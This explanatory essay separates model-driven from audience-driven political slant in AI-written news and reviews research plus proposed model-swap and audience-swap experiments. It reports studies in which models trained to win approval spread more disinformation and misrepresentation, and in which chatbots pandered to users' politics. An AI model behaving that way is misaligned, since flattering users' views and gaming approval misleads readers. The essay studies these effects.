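Supply-driven and demand-driven slant are harder to tell apart once developers train a model on what audiences like. If a publisher trains an agent on its readers' clicks and what readers want later changes, the agent will keep producing the old slant until someone retrains it. Slant that began with reader demand will then persist like supply-side bias.

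Similarly, when a developer trains a general-purpose model on users' ratings, the resulting lean is, for the developer, a response to demand. Those users wanted help with emails and homework, and they aren't the readers of Redazione Zero or Moj Kraj, so for a news outlet that rents the model, the lean comes from the supply side.

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) shows that pursuing engagement can increase slant. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini score 13,508 *New York Times* articles and found that the more engaging ones tended to be more politically polarising, even after adjusting for topic. When they told the model to make the articles more engaging, the new versions were also more polarising. Llama 3, an open-weight model, likewise produced more polarising articles after they trained it only to write engaging ones.

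The rewriting pushed articles further in the direction they already leaned. If news agents behave the same way, a model's training could determine the direction of an outlet's slant, and the outlet's pursuit of readers could determine how strong it becomes.

Cheng and colleagues then trained the model on two goals at once. The principle is to combine them with a weight, *w*, that the publisher chooses:

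combined score = *w* × engagement − (1 − *w*) × polarisation

Suppose one draft about the diner scores 8 for engagement and 6 for polarisation, and another scores 7 and 2. With *w* at 1, the first draft ranks higher, by 8 to 7, but with *w* at 0.7, the second does, by 4.3 to 3.8. The model trained on both goals wrote more engaging articles than the originals without a significant rise in polarisation, partly by avoiding provocative language and giving a more balanced view. Putting more weight on polarisation reduces engagement somewhat, so the publisher still has to decide how much slant to accept. Language models scored the articles, with checks by human raters, so the results don't measure readers' actual clicks.

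In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. In the task closest to news, each model wrote social media posts about articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities, who each chose between two posts about the same article. They then trained the model on the posts that most of these readers preferred and, in a second method, on the readers' comments as well.

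With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts also became more popular. Training on an audience's approval evidently doesn't always make a model less truthful. In a separate task, writing campaign messages for political candidates, both models used populist rhetoric slightly more often after training.

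El and Zou measured populism and disinformation but not left-right slant, so their study shows only that the pursuit of approval can change political content. They also used simulated readers and checked with real people only on sales pitches. Feroz and Kunst found that models often misjudge how readers will react to a headline. A publisher who trained an agent on simulated readers would be responding to one model's predictions of what people want. Any resulting slant would look demand-driven but could continue even if no real reader had ever wanted it.

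### When the readers are AI assistants

RuntimeWire reports that AI assistants read its pages more often than people do. Theories of demand-driven bias don't fit these readers well, because an assistant has no need to see its beliefs confirmed and won't cancel a subscription over an objectionable article. But assistants do choose some pages over others, so a publisher that wants their traffic has a reason to supply what they choose.

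Some of that choice depends on the assistant's developer, whose search tools and rules favour certain pages. If a publisher adjusts its articles to suit those tools and rules, the resulting slant is demand-driven in the sense that the publisher is responding to an audience. But a technology company sets that audience's preferences, and a handful of such companies could influence thousands of outlets. Assistants might pull news towards the centre if they favour centrist sites when choosing what to read as much as they do in the referrals that Zhou and colleagues studied.

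The assistant's user has preferences too. A question about the "wage mandate" may lead the assistant to different articles than a question about the "living wage", and a publisher that noticed this could write a version for each wording. The user may then read only the assistant's summary, which will often keep the article's slant, judging by Xia and colleagues' tests of AI browsers.

A count of page reads mixes these influences because it treats a visit on behalf of a voter the same as a visit by a crawler collecting training text. The voter's politics could give a publisher a reason to slant its news, but the publisher will rarely know what they are. The crawler is not visiting for a reader, though the text it collects may help shape the next model's lean.

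## Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the audience

To distinguish slant that comes from a model's training from slant that comes from pleasing readers, a researcher has to change one cause and keep the other fixed. Economists can't reassign human reporters at will, but they can study reporters who change jobs and see how much of their slant they keep.

### Journalists who change newspapers

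*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (October 2026), by the economists Levi Boxell, Jacob Conway and Nicolas Longuet-Marx, tracks American journalists as they moved between newspapers from 2013 to 2018. The economists measured slant with a classifier they built from RoBERTa, a small language model, and 182,538 articles that politicians had shared on Twitter. Democrats had shared more than twice as many articles as Republicans, so the economists gave each party's articles equal total weight. An article's slant is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a Republican shared it. The classifier uses only about the first 500 words of an article, but it put over 70% of the articles that people found clearly partisan on the correct side.

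They used it to score 9 million articles by 33,571 journalists at 279 newspapers, counting an article once for each author.

To interpret the scores, they assume that journalists and newspapers each have a preferred slant and bargain over both slant and pay. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its preference, so they settle on a weighted average:

slant = *w* × journalist's preferred slant + (1 − *w*) × newspaper's preferred slant

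The weight *w* is larger if the journalist cares more about slant. Suppose *w* is 0.23 and a journalist prefers a slant of 0.30. At a newspaper that wants 0.60, she writes at 0.23 × 0.30 + 0.77 × 0.60 ≈ 0.53. If she moves to one that wants 0.40, she writes at about 0.38. Her slant falls by about 0.15, which is 77% of the 0.20 gap between the newspapers.

Boxell and colleagues found that when human journalists changed newspapers, the slant of their articles closed about 77% of the gap between the two newspapers' averages. The figure would be 100% if journalists' own preferences had no effect and 0% if newspapers had no influence, and the 95% confidence interval excludes both. The change was complete by their first article at the new newspaper. A switch to more liberal or conservative subjects doesn't explain it, because the average slant of the topics they covered hardly changed.

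Journalists' job choices complicate the interpretation. A conservative journalist may accept an offer from a liberal newspaper only if that job allows more conservative articles. Modelling these choices as well raised the estimate of *w* to 0.40.

They also estimate that journalists explain 14% of the variation in average slant between newspapers, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 18.9%. In a simpler comparison, the more conservative half of newspapers scored 0.25 higher than the more liberal half, but journalists who moved from the liberal half to the conservative half shifted by only 0.17. The other 0.08, about a third of the gap, reflects differences between the two halves' journalists. Because variance depends on squared differences, a third of the gap corresponds to about a ninth of the variance, which is roughly consistent with 14%.

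The 14% estimate is valid even if journalists choose jobs that suit them, as long as the effects of those choices at the old and new newspapers balance out on average. The researchers admit that this is a strong assumption. An earlier version of the study put the figure at nearly 16%, according to Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines*. Journalists may take contacts or expertise in a subject with them, as well as their politics.

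Readers accounted for about 20% of the variation in Gentzkow and Shapiro's study, so journalists may matter nearly as much. But the rest of the variation in the newer study doesn't all come from readers, because a newspaper's preferred slant combines the wishes of its owners, advertisers, editors and readers, and all four change when a journalist moves. Job moves can therefore separate a journalist's influence from the newspaper's, but not supply from demand.

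### French hosts and a new owner

Individual journalists seem to have even less influence in broadcasting. *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025) attributes three quarters of the differences in political coverage between French outlets to the outlets themselves, and only a small part to journalists' preferences. An earlier version, *Hosting Media Bias*, studied 4,456 hosts who had worked on more than one channel. Channels accounted for about 80% of the variation in the shares of political guests' speaking time that went to the left and the right, and hosts for less than 10%.

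How much channels and hosts each account for depends on what is measured. When the researchers measured each political group's share of all guests' time, including actors and athletes, channels accounted for about 40% and hosts for 20%. The remaining 40% came from hosts working on channels with tendencies like their own.

Vincent Bolloré's takeover of a group of channels in 2015 provides better evidence about supply, because it changed the owner directly. The radical right's share of speaking time rose by about 5.5 percentage points compared with other channels, where it averaged 7.6%. Hosts became 15 percentage points less likely to stay, from a baseline of 51%, but those who stayed adapted almost fully to the new editorial line. Cagé and colleagues found that the owner paid almost nothing extra in salaries for their compliance. This counts against Baron's theory, in which journalists who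 lose the freedom to slant the news would want higher pay.

### Swapping the model and the audience

Suppose the Harlow Creek agent can use model A or model B, and can write for mainly liberal or mainly conservative readers. In a model swap, a researcher runs both models on the same saved feeds with the same charter, source pages and description of the readers. In an audience swap, the researcher keeps the model and changes only what the agent knows about its readers. The four combinations produce these average scores, with negative numbers to the left:

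| | Liberal readers | Conservative readers | Effect of audience swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Model B | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Effect of model swap | +0.4 | +0.4 | |

Replacing A with B moves the score 0.4 to the right for both audiences. Replacing liberal readers with conservative ones also moves it 0.4 to the right, whichever model the agent uses. The interaction is the difference between the two audience effects:

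interaction = [0.2 − (−0.2)] − [−0.2 − (−0.6)] = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0

If the model and the audience don't interact, their effects add up. Suppose one outlet uses model A for liberal readers and another uses model B for conservative ones. Their slant scores are 0.8 apart, and the model and the audience each contribute 0.4. A researcher with only the two outlets' articles couldn't separate these contributions, just as an economist can't tell whether a newspaper is liberal because of its staff or its readers if liberal journalists all work at newspapers with liberal readers.

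If model B instead scored −0.2 for both audiences, replacing A with B would move the score by 0.4 for liberal readers and not at all for conservative ones. The model's effect would then depend on the audience. Boxell and colleagues found that interactions between journalists and newspapers explained only 0.06% of the variation in slant, but AI models may differ more than journalists do in how readily they adapt to an audience.

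Interactions are also harder to measure than the effects. Suppose a researcher uses 30 days of saved feeds, and the effect of an audience swap varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.6. The 95% margin of error is then about 0.21 for one model's audience effect, but about 0.30 for the interaction if the two models' daily effects vary independently. An interaction estimate of zero would therefore not rule out a true interaction of about 0.30, almost as large as the 0.4 effect.

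Neither swap can explain why the four scores average −0.2, because the swaps measure only differences between scores, and adding 0.2 to every score would leave those differences unchanged. The average could come from the charter, the sources, the week's events or a lean that both models share. To interpret it, the researcher needs an outside reference point, such as human coverage of the same events. If the human articles average zero, swapping the charter and then the sources may locate the cause, but no model swap can detect a lean that every available model shares.

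### Which selection problems disappear

A researcher can randomly assign an AI model to any audience and have it write for both audiences on the same day. After the French takeover, nobody could observe how the hosts who left would have behaved under the new owner. This problem doesn't arise with an AI model, because it doesn't choose its employer and can't resign.

A model can refuse to write some stories. Suppose model B declines ten immigration stories that model A covers. If the researcher averages all the articles each model wrote, the two averages cover different stories. It is better to compare only the stories that both models completed and report the refusals separately, since a pattern of refusals may itself be slanted.

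Prompts tailored to one model can also distort the comparison. An operator who has used A for months has probably adjusted the prompts to suit it, and B may follow the same prompts badly. Keeping the prompts fixed shows what would happen if the publisher switched models without revising them. The comparison of the models themselves is fairer if someone gets equal time to adjust the prompts for each model, without seeing any slant scores.

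Keeping the source pages fixed has a drawback too, because it excludes the model's choice of sources, which is part of its effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had agents choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Most models preferred the left-leaning and centrist sources. They still chose right-leaning articles labeled with those sources' names, so the names mattered more than the content. Smaller models were less selective, so a publisher who switched to a cheaper model from the same company could change its sources without meaning to. Comparing a model swap that uses saved pages with one that lets each model search for itself would show how much of the model's effect comes from its choice of sources.

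Swapping models changes more than the political lean of the agent. If model B reads long transcripts more thoroughly than model A, it might quote the dishwashers who spoke at the end of a council meeting. The swap would correctly show that the model caused the difference, but the reason would be reading ability rather than political lean. For an open-weight model, comparing versions from before and after a single stage of post-training narrows the possible causes.

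Each combination also needs several runs, and some measures need more runs than others. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same model and prompt accounted for about 11% of the variation in how original the answers were, but 34% in how many ideas they contained.

### What the agent knows about its readers

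An operator can tell an agent about its readers directly, or the agent can infer their politics from comments and messages. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT remarks by invented voters, through its memory or its custom instructions, without naming a party. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often in answers to voters with Republican views, and "democracy" and "global" more often in answers to those with Democratic views. An audience swap should convey the readers' politics the same way the outlet does, because an agent may respond differently to a sentence in its instructions than to a hundred reader comments.

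Telling the agent "our readers are conservative" also differs from telling it "you are a conservative reporter". The second assigns it a role, so a change in slant would show that it follows instructions, not that it adapts to readers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two further causes: who the user is and what the user has said about an issue. Egorov and Sonin similarly propose varying people's stated preferences separately from their stated beliefs. For Harlow Creek, one version could describe readers as Republican voters, and another could describe them as opposed to the wage rise without mentioning party.

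An agent given no information about its readers may still guess who they are, so its articles may not be a neutral baseline. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that ordinary tests of political bias partly measure how models accommodate the person they think is asking. The researchers asked six models which answer that person wanted to hear, and tested how the models responded to askers from each party. An auditor could likewise ask a news agent to describe its likely readers, in a separate run so that the question doesn't affect the articles.

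The statistical test in that study treats each model as a single observation, which is a sensible way to support claims about models in general. If there were no effect, each model would be equally likely to shift either way, so all 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 patterns for six models would be equally likely. All six models shift in the same direction in only two of those patterns, so the lowest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. Thousands of articles from models A and B can establish how those two behave, but not how models behave in general.

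### Chatbots and simulated partisans

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users played by DeepSeek's V3.2 model. There were five kinds of user, from an anti-establishment progressive to a right-wing populist, and each could be confrontational, curious or sympathetic. The researchers ran each of the 15 resulting characters 100 times.

The characters debated immigration, elections and vaccines with the chatbots. They argued for their views but never stated their ideology. Each character ended the conversation with one codeword if it thought it had persuaded the chatbot and another if it thought it never would. The researchers then asked the chatbot factual questions in the same session, and also collected its recommendations for news sources, books and restaurants.

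The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. Both chatbots also recommended news sources that matched the user's politics. The most conservative characters received 52% of Grok's recommendations of right-wing outlets, and the most progressive received 2%.

Grok recommended conservative sources, particularly Fox News, to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did. As in the Harlow Creek example, both the model and the audience had an effect. But Grok was no more likely than ChatGPT to agree with conservative arguments, so the model's effect depended on what was measured.

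The book recommendations suggest that the effect of the audience depends on the model. Grok recommended conservative authors to the most conservative characters over 90% of the time and to the most progressive ones less than 4% of the time. ChatGPT rarely recommended conservative authors to anyone, although it recommended them more often to conservative characters. These figures are rough because the researchers could classify the author for only about half the recommended books.

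Factual answers changed much less. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT said "no" outright in about 60% to 70% of its answers to the most conservative characters, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. The other answers usually acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. But ChatGPT almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, and its explanation of global warming didn't vary with the user's politics. A news agent might adapt to its readers on some subjects but not others, so an audience swap should cover several subjects.

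The simulated users argued more clearly and consistently than most people, so Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit. The DeepSeek characters themselves judged whether the chatbot had agreed. Confrontational characters reported agreement less often than sympathetic ones at every point on the political spectrum, even though the researchers say this tone produced the strongest pandering. Perhaps the confrontational characters were harder to satisfy, in which case the codewords partly measure the user's temperament.

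The debates also don't separate the effect of a user's identity from the effect of their arguments. A chatbot that gives in to any persistent debater would agree with both sides without inferring anyone's politics. The recommendations are better evidence that ChatGPT inferred users' politics, because nobody had argued about restaurants. The most progressive of the five groups received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food restaurants, compared with the 20% expected from an even split.

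To check whether real conversations showed a similar effect, the researchers analysed 7,674 political conversations between people and older versions of ChatGPT. They used 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", to score each side of a conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher. Across different conversations by the same user, the difference was 0.42 points. This suggests that ChatGPT was responding to the user's wording, regardless of the user's settled politics. Some of the effect may be harmless, since an answer often has to repeat the terms of the question.

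According to Fortune (2025), an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections found that models can be sensitive to steering. Those answers came from conversations, whereas a news agent usually writes one article for many people who never speak to it. The finding makes an audience effect plausible for news agents but provides little evidence of its size.

### When operators respond to readers

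Readers can influence slant even if the agent knows nothing about them. Suppose the Harlow Creek publisher starts with model A, loses conservative subscribers and switches to model B, which moves the articles 0.4 to the right. The shift is demand-driven, because the publisher chose B in response to the readers and would have kept A in a liberal town. In a model swap, however, the shift will appear to come from the supply side, because B produced all of it.

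Experiments on one system hold the operator's choices fixed, so they can't show the effect of those choices. Boxell and colleagues' model gives an idea of how large it could be. Replacing an all-Democratic pool of journalists with an all-Republican one moves the average article 0.21 standard deviations to the right if newspapers stay the same size, but 0.29 if they can grow or shrink. Testing one agent is like the first calculation, because it leaves out changes in which outlets expand and which models they use.

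Simulating readers' reactions doesn't solve the problem, because the results depend on how the researcher describes the readers. In one of El and Zou's experiments, training the Qwen model to win over simulated customers increased misrepresentation in its sales pitches by 57% if the customers had detailed biographies, but by 9% if they had only short demographic profiles. Misrepresentation was rare in both cases, so these percentages are imprecise.

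The most useful field data would be dated records of every change to an outlet's model and prompts, along with the subscription and click figures the operator saw before each change. If operators who lose subscribers tend to move their agents to the right in conservative towns and to the left in liberal ones, readers are influencing the news through the operators.

When a provider withdraws a model, some outlets have to switch for reasons unrelated to their readers, which creates a natural experiment. Suppose 20 outlets have to replace A with B, while 20 others already use B. In the first month, the outlets that switched move 0.40 to the right and the others move 0.05, so the estimated effect of switching is 0.35. If the difference shrinks to 0.10 after six months, operators have probably revised their prompts to undo most of the change. Their records would show whether readers complained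 before the revisions.

Daily News's 45 local papers share a platform but serve different towns, so researchers could test whether each paper's slant follows the local vote, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did for printed newspapers. If slant follows the vote only at the 34 papers with a human editor, the editors are a likelier explanation than the model. But the towns whose papers have no editor may differ in other ways, and local sources also tend to reflect local politics.

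A field experiment could avoid these problems. For several months, the company could show a random half of its editors detailed figures on what their readers click, and withhold them from the rest. If papers whose editors saw the figures moved further towards their towns' politics, the cause would be the editors' response to readers, because the model, the platform and the towns' politics would be the same on average in both groups.
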